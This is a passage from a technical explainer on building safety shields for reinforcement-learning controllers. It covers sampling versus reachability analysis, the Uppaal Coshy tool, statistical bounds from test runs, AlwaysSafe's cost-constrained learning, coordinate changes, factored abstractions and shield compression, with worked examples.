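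These results show that no program can find exactly the right transitions for every hybrid system. The shield's guarantee still holds if a program includes extra transitions, but not if it misses some.

### Too many arrows: reachability tools

A reachability tool starts with the whole cell and advances it in short time steps, computing at each step a set that contains every state the system could have reached. If the system is random, the tool includes every possible outcome and ignores the probabilities. At the end of the period, it adds a transition from the starting cell to every cell that the final set touches.

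The result is an overapproximation, so the theorem behind the shield still applies, but some of its transitions are spurious. Shorter time steps make the sets tighter but the computation slower. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues needed steps of 0.001 seconds, or 100 steps for each pair of a cell and an action.

### Too few arrows: simulation

Brorholt and colleagues propose simulating the system from a regular grid of points inside each cell and adding a transition from that cell to every cell where a simulation ends. With n points per dimension and k dimensions, this takes nᵏ simulations per action. The ball has two dimensions, so four points per dimension require 16 simulations. The method needs only a simulator, so it works for dynamics that no reachability tool can handle.

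If the simulator is accurate, every transition found by sampling is real, but some real transitions may be missing, so the sampled model is an underapproximation. Missing transitions leave the opponent fewer moves, so solving the game deletes fewer cells. The sampled shield therefore allows every action that the exact shield on the same grid would allow, and possibly unsafe actions as well.

In the tank example with cells of width 1, simulating "off" with its average drop of 1.0 takes the level from 2.0, the lowest point of the cell [2, 3), to 1.0, which is still safe. Every other starting level in the cell ends higher, so all the simulations end in [1, 2), and the shield allows "off". But the largest drop is 1.2, which takes the level from 2.0 to 0.8, below the limit. If all drops between 0.8 and 1.2 are equally likely, choosing "off" at level 2.0 violates the requirement half the time.

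Sampling more starting levels in the cell would not reveal the missing transition, because the error comes from the drop. The modeller can instead treat the drop as another dimension and sample it too, or use its worst value if that is known. For example, simulating a drop of 1.2 from level 2.0 reveals the transition.

The same example shows why a sampled shield can look better than a sound one. If the simulations of "on" also use its average effect, the sampled shield allows both actions throughout [2, 4), while the exact shield for this grid allows only one action in each cell. Both actions are safe in [2.2, 3.8), which is four fifths of that range, so the extra freedom is dangerous only in [2, 2.2) and [3.8, 4).

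Sampling can miss transitions even when nothing is random. While the ball is in flight, the states that start in a rectangular cell end up filling a slanted parallelogram, which can overlap a corner of a neighbouring cell without any sampled end point landing there. A simulation also records only the system's state at the end of the period. If the system enters an unsafe state and leaves it within the period, the transition does not show the violation, unless the model has an error state that the system cannot leave.

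Many missed transitions do no harm, because the shield blocks an action as soon as one successor lies outside the safe set. A missed transition matters only if it leads outside that set and the simulations found no other that does. To measure how many transitions they missed, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and simulated one random action from each. With three points per dimension and cells of width 1 or less, the sampled model contained the resulting transition more than 99% of the time. Adding points improved this figure more than shrinking the cells did.

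### Nineteen minutes against 41 hours

Brorholt and colleagues compared sampling with JuliaReach, a reachability tool, on the ball example. A grid with cells 0.02 wide has 900,000 cells, and one with cells 0.01 wide has 3.6 million. They tested each sampled shield by having it correct an agent that picked actions at random for a million episodes.

| Cell width | Method | Setting | Time | Result |
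|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 16 points per dimension | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run found |
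| 0.01 | JuliaReach | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start not proved safe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield safe by construction |

Sampling with four points per dimension was about 130 times as fast as the successful JuliaReach run. The two shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious. The comparison favours JuliaReach because the ball's dynamics are linear, and reachability tools are slower on nonlinear dynamics. Much of the computing time is due to the number of cells, since with two actions, 3.6 million cells require about 7.2 million separate reachability computations.

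The unsafe run in the table shows that the shield from two points per dimension at width 0.02 is wrong, whereas JuliaReach's failure with a time step of 0.002 shows only that its sets were too loose, since the shorter step produced a valid shield on the same grid. At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists, but sampling produced a shield that passed the test. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach's conservatism may be the reason.

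They also built sampled shields for three larger models: the car-following task, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The slowest to build, for the oil pump with 1.1 million cells and four points per dimension, took 5 hours 23 minutes. None of the shields they tested on these models allowed an unsafe run.

For the converter with cells of width 0.05, sampling two points per dimension gave a shield that passed the million-episode test. Sampling three or four points found more transitions, which put the starting state outside the safe set and left no usable shield. Since sampled transitions are real, the starting state must also be outside the safe set when every transition on this grid is included. The two-point shield therefore exists only because sampling missed some transitions. It may still be safe, because the starting state may be excluded only due to spurious paths, which the real system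 cannot follow, but the test runs are the only evidence of its safety.

### What a test without failures proves

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 1% when p is larger than about 4.6/N, because ln 100 is about 4.6. So if N runs all succeed, we can claim with one-sided confidence of 99% that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − 4.6/N.

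For a million runs the bound is 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for the three larger models, but for the ball they report 99.9999%, which would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure. Their test supports only the lower figure, which allows almost five failures per million runs.

Such intervals are routinely calculated in statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from random simulations. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many tools use methods whose intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. One is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which has zero width if no run fails, as though the test had proved perfect safety. They recommend, among others, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true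 probability at least as often as its confidence level states, whatever that probability is. Because this interval is two-sided, its upper bound on the failure probability after N runs without a failure is about 5.3/N at 99% confidence, rather than the one-sided 4.6/N.

This guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If the tester recalculates the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, the interval can miss the true value too often. According to *Confidence Intervals*, a page in the documentation of the modelling tool UPPAAL, the tool uses the Clopper–Pearson method, but applies it in this sequential way when the user does not specify a number of runs. With the default settings it can stop after 72 runs, which is too few to support a strong safety claim. Users who want the full guarantee need to specify the number of runs themselves.

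The result also applies only to the agent used in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one might already avoid danger and so rarely test the shield. But if the shield fails only after a specific sequence of 40 choices between two allowed actions, a random agent would make that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. A trained agent might make it in every run if it leads to reward. The trained agent therefore has to be tested separately, and again after any retraining. A sound shield avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every agent.

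### Training under a sampled shield

Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents with these shields on the four models and on a random walk, in which the agent must cover a distance before time runs out. For comparison, they trained unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs. Unshielded agents with small penalties had the lowest costs but violated the safety requirement. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out.

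Training under the shield generally had the same advantage across the models as described earlier for the car-following task. For the ball, it also converged faster and produced a simpler strategy, because the agent never explored the unsafe part of the state space.

When an agent receives its shield late, the rule for choosing among the safe actions also affects how often the shield intervenes. In the car-following task, a rule that minimised interventions reduced them by 15% compared with random choice but raised the cost by 3.7%. The rule that minimised cost increased interventions by 29%.

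### How Uppaal Coshy automates sampling

In 2023 the modeller had to write the sampling procedure by hand for each system. Brorholt and colleagues automated it in their 2025 tool, Uppaal Coshy. Uppaal already had exact methods for computing safe strategies, but these work on timed games, which symbolic techniques can solve, as UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* describes. Coshy accepts far more general models, including those with nonlinear dynamics and calls to external program code, but its answers are approximate.

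For each cell and action, Coshy simulates from nᵏ evenly spaced points, including points on the cell's edges. Each simulation runs until the agent's next decision, so the interval between decisions can vary, whereas the 2023 method required a fixed period. In one version of the ball example, the interval varies randomly between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds.

Coshy also uses sample points to determine the initial set of safe cells. It counts a cell as safe if every sampled state in it meets the requirement, so it can miss an unsafe strip between the points. This second source of error disappears if the model marks every violation with a separate error location, as the ball model does with "Stop", because all states in a cell share the same location and one sample is enough.

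Coshy handles randomness less systematically than its predecessor. Brorholt and colleagues found it difficult to detect automatically which parts of a Uppaal model are random, so the simulator draws outcomes from the model's own distributions. Coshy repeats each simulation m times, where m is set by the user.

Random sampling is more likely to miss a dangerous outcome when that outcome is rare. Under "off" at level 2.0, the tank drops below 1 with probability 1/2 if all drops are equally likely. A single draw from that point misses the transition half the time, while 20 draws miss it about once in a million times. But if the dangerous outcome were a leak with a probability of 1 in 1,000, 20 draws would miss it 98% of the time. Systematic sampling of a known range includes the extremes, however rare they are.

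Random draws also let Coshy handle unbounded disturbances, such as gusts of any strength, for which an exact game may have no useful shield. Coshy can still produce one because its simulations leave out the rarest outcomes. That shield protects against typical disturbances, and testing is needed to estimate the remaining risk.

The grid covers only a bounded region, and it can be hard to tell in advance how far a system may stray. Coshy sends every simulation that leaves the region to one extra cell, whose only transitions lead back to itself. The user can choose how to treat this cell or have Coshy decide whether it is safe by sampling states outside the region. In the ball example, the region covers heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 metres per second, and the sampled states include a ball "stopped" at a height of 22 metres. That state may never occur, but it makes the extra cell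 unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, since the hit could send it out of the region.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the tool on four models.

| Model | Points per dimension | Repetitions (m) | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 s |
| Voltage converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 s |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 s |
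| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 s |

The converter took longer than the ball despite having about a tenth as many cells. Its outcomes vary widely, so each sampled state needed 20 simulations per action.

For each model, 10,000 test runs produced no violation. By the two-sided Clopper–Pearson method, this supports a safety probability of at least 99.947% per run. (Brorholt and colleagues print 99.47% in their summary of these tests, apparently a slip, since their own analysis of the ball gives a failure probability of at most 0.00053.)

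The shield also changed what the agent learned in the ball example. An agent trained without the shield, and only to minimise the number of hits, learned never to hit the ball, which ended at rest in all 10,000 test runs. An agent trained for the same goal under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds and kept it bouncing in all 10,000 runs.

Most of the computation in these examples comes from the large number of cells. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) attribute this to rectangular grids that do not line up with the system's motion, so that a coarse grid rarely works and a fine one often takes too much computation. They change the coordinates before drawing the grid. For the ball, they replace height with mechanical energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, which changes only when the ball bounces or the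 agent hits it. Coshy then needed 1,300 cells instead of 1.43 million and computed a shield in 5 seconds.

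## Which details can be dropped, and how should states be grouped?

A grid with m divisions in each of k dimensions has mᵏ cells. With 30 divisions, that makes 900 cells in two dimensions, 810,000 in four and about 656 billion in eight. Published experiments use grids close to the four-dimensional size. The finest grid for the bouncing ball had 3.6 million cells in two dimensions. Peper and colleagues used up to a million cells for a unicycle with three dimensions, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) used 30⁴ = 810,000 for a robot with four. The eight-dimensional grid would have about 180,000 times as many cells as the bouncing-ball grid, the largest of these.

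A grid of at most a million cells allows 1,000 divisions per dimension in two dimensions, 31 in four and only 5 in eight. Five divisions are about as coarse as the tank grid of width 1, whose shield left the agent no choice of action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) limits its method to discrete or low-dimensional continuous states because the number of cells grows so quickly with dimension, which it calls the usual state explosion of abstraction-based methods.

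An engineer can use fewer dimensions, choose cells that suit the system better, or store the results more compactly. Only the first lowers the exponent in mᵏ.

### Dropping variables

The cart-pole, a standard test problem, is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The four state variables are the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. In their 2024 work on state-space transformation, Brorholt and colleagues wanted a shield to keep the pole within about 12 degrees of upright. The pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the force, but not on the cart's position or velocity, so they computed the shield on a 30 × 30 grid over the two pole variables. This grid has 900 cells, whereas one over all four variables at the same resolution would have 810,000. The agent still observes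 the cart because its reward depends on keeping the cart near its starting point.

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives a general procedure for finding the variables to keep. It starts with the variables that directly determine safety, adds every variable that influences one of these in a single step, under any action, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is the set of ancestors. For the cart-pole, the procedure starts with the angle, adds the angular velocity and stops. If running off the end of the track also counted as unsafe, it would start with the cart's position too and keep all four variables.

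Dropping a variable outside this set affects neither soundness nor precision, because the remaining variables behave the same way whatever its value. Dropping an ancestor is riskier. Suppose the tank from the earlier example has a second outlet, which someone else may open or close between steps. While it is open, "off" lowers the level by 1.8 to 2.2 instead of 0.8 to 1.2, and "on" works as before. The outlet influences the level, but a modeller might still leave its state out of the grid to reduce the number of cells.

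A simulator still needs a value for an omitted variable such as the outlet. Brorholt and colleagues explain that Uppaal Coshy takes this value from the model's initial state. If the outlet is closed at the start, the tool computes the old shield, which allows "off" from level 2.2 upwards at a cell width of 0.2. But at level 2.3 with the outlet open, "off" takes the tank to between 0.1 and 0.5, which is below the lower limit of 1, so the shield is unsound.

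The modeller can omit the outlet and keep the shield sound by drawing arrows for both the open and closed positions, which in effect lets the opponent control the outlet. "Off" can then lower the level by 0.8 to 2.2, so the shield allows it only at level 3.2 or above. Keeping the outlet as a variable doubles the number of cells but restores the lost choices when the outlet is closed.

| Treatment of the outlet | Safe cells | Both actions allowed | Sound |
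|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at "closed" | 20 | [2.2, 3.8) | No |
| Omitted, with arrows for both positions | 20 | [3.2, 3.8) | Yes |
| Kept as a variable | 40 | [2.2, 3.8) if closed, [3.2, 3.8) if open | Yes |

As a rule of thumb, Brorholt and colleagues omit a variable if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance. The bouncing-ball model, for example, has both kinds, a clock that is always zero when the agent acts and a counter of hits. Test runs on the full model of the tank would reveal the bad shield, because the outlet still opens there. If the model itself leaves out the outlet, no test on it can reveal the error.

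### AlwaysSafe: keeping the expected cost within a bound

Simão and colleagues use dropped variables to give a different kind of guarantee from a shield's. They work with constrained MDPs, which have a cost C(s, a) alongside the reward R(s, a). An episode lasts H steps, and the agent has to

maximise E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ,

where E is the expected value, each sum runs over the H steps and ĉ is the cost bound. The constraint concerns an average, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes cost much more than ĉ.

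The agent learns in the real environment and must respect the bound from the first episode. It starts without knowing the rewards or the full transition probabilities, but it has a correct abstract model of whatever affects the cost. Simão and colleagues argue that experts can often supply such a model. For example, a robot arm may overheat if it moves too many times in a row, regardless of where its target is.

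The abstraction has to satisfy a condition called cost-model irrelevance. If it puts states s₁ and s₂ in the same group, then for every action a:

- C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a), and
- the probability of moving into each group is the same from s₁ as from s₂.

This condition is bisimulation with the cost in place of the reward, and keeping only the ancestors of the cost satisfies it. It preserves the expected cost of any policy that chooses actions the same way in all states of a group, which can be shown by working backwards from the last step. At the last step, grouped states have the same expected cost because each action costs the same in all of them. At any earlier step, the expected remaining cost is the immediate cost plus an average of the expected costs from the groups the agent may enter next. Grouped states have the same immediate cost and the same probability of leading to each group, so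 their totals are also equal. The abstract probabilities are weighted averages over the states in each group, as in the reward-preserving abstractions described earlier, but here the weights make no difference because the probabilities being averaged are equal.

In one example, an episode has two steps. The first leads to state X with probability 0.9 or state Y with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. In both states, action a has a cost of 1 and action b has a cost of 0. In X only a earns a reward of 1, and in Y only b does. The bound ĉ is 0.1. X and Y differ only in their rewards, so the abstraction merges them.

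The best policy always chooses b in Y, and chooses a in X with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. It earns 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 0.2 on average. A policy on the abstract states cannot distinguish X from Y, so it can choose a with probability at most 0.1, and it earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both policies incur a cost of 1 in a tenth of all episodes. If that cost stood for a collision, the best policy would crash that often and still satisfy the constraint.

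#### The linear program

For a known constrained MDP, a linear program finds the best policy. Its variables yₜ(s, a) are the probabilities that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. The expected reward is the sum of yₜ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, and the expected cost has the same form. Further constraints require the probabilities at the first step to match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in a state at step t to equal the probability of arriving there from step t − 1. Dividing yₜ(s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the policy's probability of choosing a in state s at step t.

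AlwaysSafe adds a second set of variables, zₜ(g, a), for each group g:

zₜ(g, a) = Σ yₜ(s, a), over the states s in g

Σ zₜ(g, a) · C(g, a) ≤ ĉ, over all groups, actions and steps

Σ zₜ(g′, a) over a = Σ P(g′ | g, a) · zₜ₋₁(g, a) over g and a

The last two lines use only the known abstract model. The y variables depend on transition probabilities that the agent has to estimate, so the program may pick any probabilities within a confidence interval around the estimates. It also adds a bonus to the estimated rewards, and this bonus is larger for actions the agent has seldom tried. This optimism makes the agent explore.

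The solution gives two policies. The abstract policy, computed from z, stays within the bound from the first episode but cannot use the dropped variables. The ground policy, computed from y, can use them but may exceed the bound. For example, suppose the bound is 0.1 and the true probability of X is 0.9, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 1. The program uses the optimistic value, 0.8, so the ground policy chooses a in X with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The true expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the bound.

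AlwaysSafe therefore runs a second linear program to find the highest expected cost the ground policy could have under any transition probabilities in the intervals. If this exceeds ĉ, the agent uses the abstract policy instead. But an optimal policy's expected cost often equals its bound, so even a little uncertainty can make it fail the check. Another version recomputes the ground policy with lower and lower bounds until one passes. In the example, a bound of 0.08 gives a probability of 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 in X. In the worst case, X is certain and the expected cost is exactly 0.1. This policy earns 0.19, more than the abstract policy's 0.18, and more data would bring its reward closer to 0.2.

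Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds ĉ. Here, 1 − δ is the confidence that the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. The abstract policy stays within the bound even if the intervals are wrong. Both guarantees require the abstract model to be correct.

#### What the experiments found

AlwaysSafe was tested in three environments, with 100 runs in each, against OptCMDP, an earlier optimistic algorithm that has no abstract model. In the first environment, the agent can stay where it is at no cost or move to the next of three states, which costs 1 and gives a reward equal to the current state's number. Episodes have six steps, and the cost bound is 3. Only the action affects the cost, so the abstraction merges all the states into one. OptCMDP earned more reward than the best policy within the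 bound, but only by exceeding it. Every version of AlwaysSafe stayed within the bound, but only the version that lowers the bound until the policy passes the safety check reached the optimal reward.

In the second environment, the two-step example, the ground policy exceeded the bound without the check, and with the check alone the agent never switched away from the abstract policy. When the researchers cut the bound to 0.9ĉ by hand, the agent switched after about 500 episodes but still fell short of the optimum. Again, only the version with the automatic search reached the optimum safely.

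The third environment was a 4 × 6 grid with a cliff along one side. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstraction drops nothing. OptCMDP exceeded the cost bound of 2 for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward during training, probably because the bound kept the agent away from the edge, where it loses 100 points of reward if it falls.

The cliff problem also shows that a policy can meet the bound on average while exceeding it in individual episodes. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) explains that the best policy picks one of two routes with equal probability. One runs along the top row and has a cost of 0. The other is two moves shorter but passes closer to the cliff and has a cost of 4. The average cost is 2, as required, but half of the episodes have a cost of twice the bound.

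A bound of zero is an exception. Costs are never negative, so if the average is zero, the probability of an episode with any cost is also zero. Simão's thesis includes a taxi problem in which running out of fuel costs 1 and the bound is 0. The abstraction drops the passenger's location and destination. The constraint requires that the taxi never run out of fuel, which is what a shield would enforce.

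The thesis also reports that the experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires and gave the algorithm a list of each state's possible successors. The theorem still covers the abstract policy, which doesn't rely on the intervals, but it doesn't cover the ground policies in these runs. The evidence that the ground policies stay within the bound is therefore only empirical.

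### Changing the coordinates

Even when every remaining variable matters, a different choice of cells can reduce the number of cells needed. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a point that circles a round obstacle at the origin. The point's distance from the origin never changes, so it never hits the obstacle if it starts outside it. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, some states in each cell move to cells nearer the obstacle. Cells that can lead to unsafe ones are deleted as unsafe too, and the deletions spread until no safe cell is left. In polar coordinates, each cell is a piece of a ring. The point stays in its ring, so all the cells that are safe at the start remain safe.

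The method finds a cell's arrows in the new coordinates by converting the cell to the original coordinates, applying the dynamics, and converting the result back. It adds an arrow to every cell that the result touches. If the method finds every successor when it applies the dynamics, no required arrow is missing, and the shield is sound in both coordinate systems. Brorholt and colleagues used sampling for this step in their experiments, so those shields have only the statistical support described in the previous section.

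The argument also allows a transformation that sends several states to one point, provided that the method follows all of them, but such a transformation loses information. For the bouncing ball, energy and velocity together determine the height, so replacing height with energy loses nothing. Brorholt and colleagues also tried energy and height, which determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and the resulting shield marked every cell unsafe.

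This kind of transformation also requires care in choosing the initial safe cells. The published formula accepts a cell if every point in it is the image of some safe state. If an unsafe state has the same image as a safe one, the formula can accept a cell that contains the unsafe state. The fix is to accept a cell only if every state that maps into it is safe. The two rules are the same when the transformation is one-to-one.

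Brorholt and colleagues had no ready-made quantity such as energy for the cart-pole, so they looked for a transformation experimentally. On a 20 × 20 grid, the full computation deleted every cell, so they stopped it after three rounds to get a rough picture of the boundaries between the allowed actions. They fitted a cubic curve p(θ) midway between the upper and lower boundaries and replaced the angular velocity ω with ω − p(θ), which flattens the boundaries. In the new coordinates, 400 cells were enough for a shield. Stopping early doesn't compromise this shield, because they used the three-round result only to choose the coordinates and ran the final computation in full.

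| Model | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Cart-pole | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 |

Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye, so that the two shields for each model looked similar when plotted. The ratios are therefore approximate, but the factor of 800 for the ball is large enough to tolerate considerable error. For the satellite, the computing time fell from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The new shield also let the satellite fly close to the central obstacle, where the old one had marked a wide band of safe states as unsafe.

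The new shield also helped the agents. The satellite earns a reward for each destination it visits, and its average return was 1.499 under the new shield, compared with 0.786 under the old one and 1.123 with no shield. These agents all learned in the original coordinates. Using the new coordinates for the satellite agent's training as well as for its shield reduced its return to 1.176, so a change of coordinates that improves a shield doesn't necessarily help the agent learn.

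### Moving the cell boundaries

Peper and colleagues keep the coordinates and the number of cells, and adjust the widths of the cells instead. If a dimension has length L and m intervals, each interval j has an adjustable weight wⱼ and the width

L · ln(1 + exp(wⱼ)) / Σ ln(1 + exp(wᵢ)), with the sum over all m intervals.

For any weights, the widths are positive and add up to L, so there are no gaps between cells. After choosing the widths, the program approximates the dynamics in each cell by a linear function. It enlarges the resulting box by a bound on the approximation error and draws an arrow to every cell the box touches. The abstraction is sound for any weights, and a poor search can only make it less precise.

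The search needs a measure of how much spurious behaviour a grid allows. For each cell, the paper's measure takes the real run that best matches the abstract runs from that cell and finds the greatest distance between them over a fixed number of steps. The grid's score is the largest of these distances. The score took 2.4 to 84 seconds to compute per grid, and it can't be used for gradient descent because it does not vary smoothly with the weights. S³ is a smooth substitute that takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds to compute. Its correlation with the original score ranged from 0.46 to 0.88 across random grids.

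Peper and colleagues compared the optimised grids with two alternatives of about the same size. One starts from a slightly coarser uniform grid and splits cells along spurious counterexamples. The other, published by Weber, Rungger and Reissig in 2017, uses identical cells and chooses the best proportions for them. The system actually meets its requirement in a certain region, and the table gives the share of that region that each abstraction could verify.

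| System | Cells | Splitting cells | Best proportions | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 4,900 | 91.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Spiral | 10,000 | 93.9% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 23.4% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Unicycle | 1,000,000 | 45.2% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| Mountain car | 4,900 | 13.0% | 17.2% | 23.4% |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 43.6% | 27.6% | 30.0% |

S³ did best in two of the six cases. It was always much faster than splitting cells (18 minutes instead of 71 for the largest grid), but hardly faster than choosing the best proportions. For the unicycle, going from 125,000 to a million cells raised the verified share from 24.9% to 78.6%, far more than moving the boundaries did at either size. The methods adjust different things, and Peper and colleagues suggest using them together.

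The method assumes a deterministic system with a known controller, so it suits verifying a finished policy. A shield would need transitions for every action, and boundaries between groups of states that suit one controller may not suit others.

### Factoring the transition probabilities

If an abstraction keeps probabilities, the transitions can take up far more memory than the cells. An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each combination of starting cell, action and destination. With m divisions in each of k dimensions and |A| actions, that is 2 · m²ᵏ · |A| numbers. Nazeri and colleagues' robot has two position coordinates, two velocity coordinates and nine actions, so with m = 30 the interval MDP would store about 12 trillion numbers.

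Their factored abstraction stores bounds for each coordinate separately. To bound the probability of reaching a particular cell, it multiplies the bounds for the cell's interval in each coordinate. It stores 2 · k · mᵏ⁺¹ · |A| numbers, or about 1.7 billion for the robot, which is 6,750 times fewer than the ordinary abstraction. The actual reduction in memory is smaller because programs do not store transitions with probability zero. Nazeri and colleagues measured 80 gigabytes for the ordinary abstraction and 3.4 gigabytes for the factored one. Only the factored one could run on their computer, which had 18 gigabytes of memory.

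Multiplying the coordinates' probabilities is correct only if the random disturbances to different coordinates are independent, though the dynamics may still link the coordinates, as when a robot's next position depends on its velocity. For example, suppose a gust pushes a robot either left and back or right and forward, each with probability 1/2. "Left" and "back" each have probability 1/2, so multiplying gives 1/4 for "left and back", but the true probability is 1/2. If a hole lies in that direction, the factored model gives half the true risk of falling in, so it is unsound.

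Nazeri and colleagues estimate the probabilities from samples, so their abstraction is sound only with a stated confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. They also need a known limit on how fast each coordinate's next value can change with the current state and action. With 25,000 samples for each cell and action, they proved that the four-dimensional robot could reach its goal with probability at least 86.8%. For a three-dimensional unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle on the way to its goal, they proved a lower bound of 92.2% with the factored abstraction and 86.1% with the ordinary one. The factored bounds were tighter partly because there are fewer probabilities to estimate, so each estimate can have a larger share of the 5% chance of error.

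Factoring shrinks the transition table but leaves the number of cells at mᵏ. In eight dimensions, the robot's grid would still have 656 billion cells.

### Storing a shield compactly

A finished shield needs much less detail than the computation that produced it. In the tank example with cells of width 0.2, the 20 safe cells form three regions: "on" only below 2.2, both actions from 2.2 to 3.8, and "off" only from 3.8 up. A decision tree can store such regions. Each branching point compares one variable with a number, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. For a safe level in the tank, two comparisons are enough to find the allowed actions.

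The merging step in Uppaal Coshy, mentioned earlier, is an algorithm called CAAP, short for "Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings". It starts from one cell and extends it in one dimension at a time, as long as the new region follows three rules:

1. All cells in the region allow the same actions.
2. The region does not overlap any region that the algorithm has already completed.
3. Whatever the region leaves over of an original cell or block is itself a rectangle, or nothing at all.

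The third rule prevents an extension from cutting an old block into several pieces, which could increase the total number of regions. When the algorithm can't extend a region any further, it completes that region and starts another. It doesn't always find the fewest possible regions, since it never revisits a completed one.

For the bouncing ball, CAAP reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds. Half of the original cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and these are all unsafe. A random-walk shield shrank from 40,000 cells to 60 regions. Changing the coordinates first also helps. When Coshy computed the ball's shield using energy and velocity, the shield had 1,300 cells, which CAAP reduced to 79 regions. Changing coordinates also helped in the 2024 experiments, which used a different reduction method. The satellite's shield became a tree with 4,913 nodes in the original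 coordinates and 544 in polar coordinates.

CAAP preserves soundness because it leaves the allowed actions unchanged, but it cannot repair a shield that sampling has made unsound. Many other programs learn a decision tree that only approximates a table of actions, so the tree may allow an action that the original shield blocks. Both approaches still require computing the shield on the full grid first.

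## How can an agent record unsafe behaviour in an abstract model as it learns?

The methods described so far all start with some knowledge of the danger, such as equations, a simulator or an expert's model of what affects safety. A robot on unfamiliar ground may have none of these. It can detect a failure, such as a wheel dropping into a hole, but nobody can tell it beforehand where the holes are. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) addresses this case with an agent that builds a finite abstraction from its own experience, including its failures. The agent uses the abstraction to practise offline, on recorded data, before it returns to the real environment.

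In the online phases, the agent learns in the real environment by ordinary Q-learning or by DQN, a version that stores the action values in a neural network instead of a table. The probability that an episode reaches an unsafe state must be at most λ, the safety threshold. After every episode, the program updates its estimate of this failure probability. It interrupts the online phase if the odds that the failure probability exceeds λ are higher than a preset number, the Bayes factor. Ji and Filieri set the factor to 1, so the program interrupts the phase as soon as the failure probability is more likely than not to exceed λ, but never before 50 episodes. If λ is 0.2 and the program initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, ten failures in the first 50 episodes are enough to interrupt the phase.

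### Covering the failures with boxes

The program labels every state the agent has visited as safe or unsafe, and assumes the labels never change. It then looks for the smallest number of boxes that together contain every visited unsafe state and at most a fraction f of the visited safe ones. This is a form of the red-blue set cover problem, which involves covering all the points of one colour and few of the other. The boxes are axis-aligned, and each side is at least d long.

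The drawing shows a floor of 24 squares after a few episodes. The robot has visited the squares marked "o" safely and has failed in those marked "x". It has never been to the squares marked with a dot.

```
    +-------+
4   | x   x | o   .   .   .
    +-------+
3     o   .   o   .   o   .
                    +-------+
2     o   o   .   . | o   x |
1     o   o   .   o | x   . |
                    +-------+
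      1   2   3   4   5   6
```

A single box around all four failures would cover the whole floor, including all ten safe squares. The two boxes in the drawing cover only one safe square, (5, 2), or 10% of them. If f is 0.1, the program can stop with these two boxes. If f is 0.05, it has to replace the lower box with two smaller ones, one for each failure, and the three boxes then cover no safe squares.

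The lower box also contains (6, 1), which the robot has never visited. The program treats this square as unsafe only because of its neighbours. Every unvisited square outside the boxes counts as safe, because the program starts by treating the whole state space as safe. If (4, 2) is a hole, the model will not record the hole until the robot has driven into it.

When a new failure occurs in a region labelled safe, the program revises that region instead of starting again. It puts a box of the minimum size around the failure and splits the rest of the region to fit around the box.

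### Estimating and merging the abstract states

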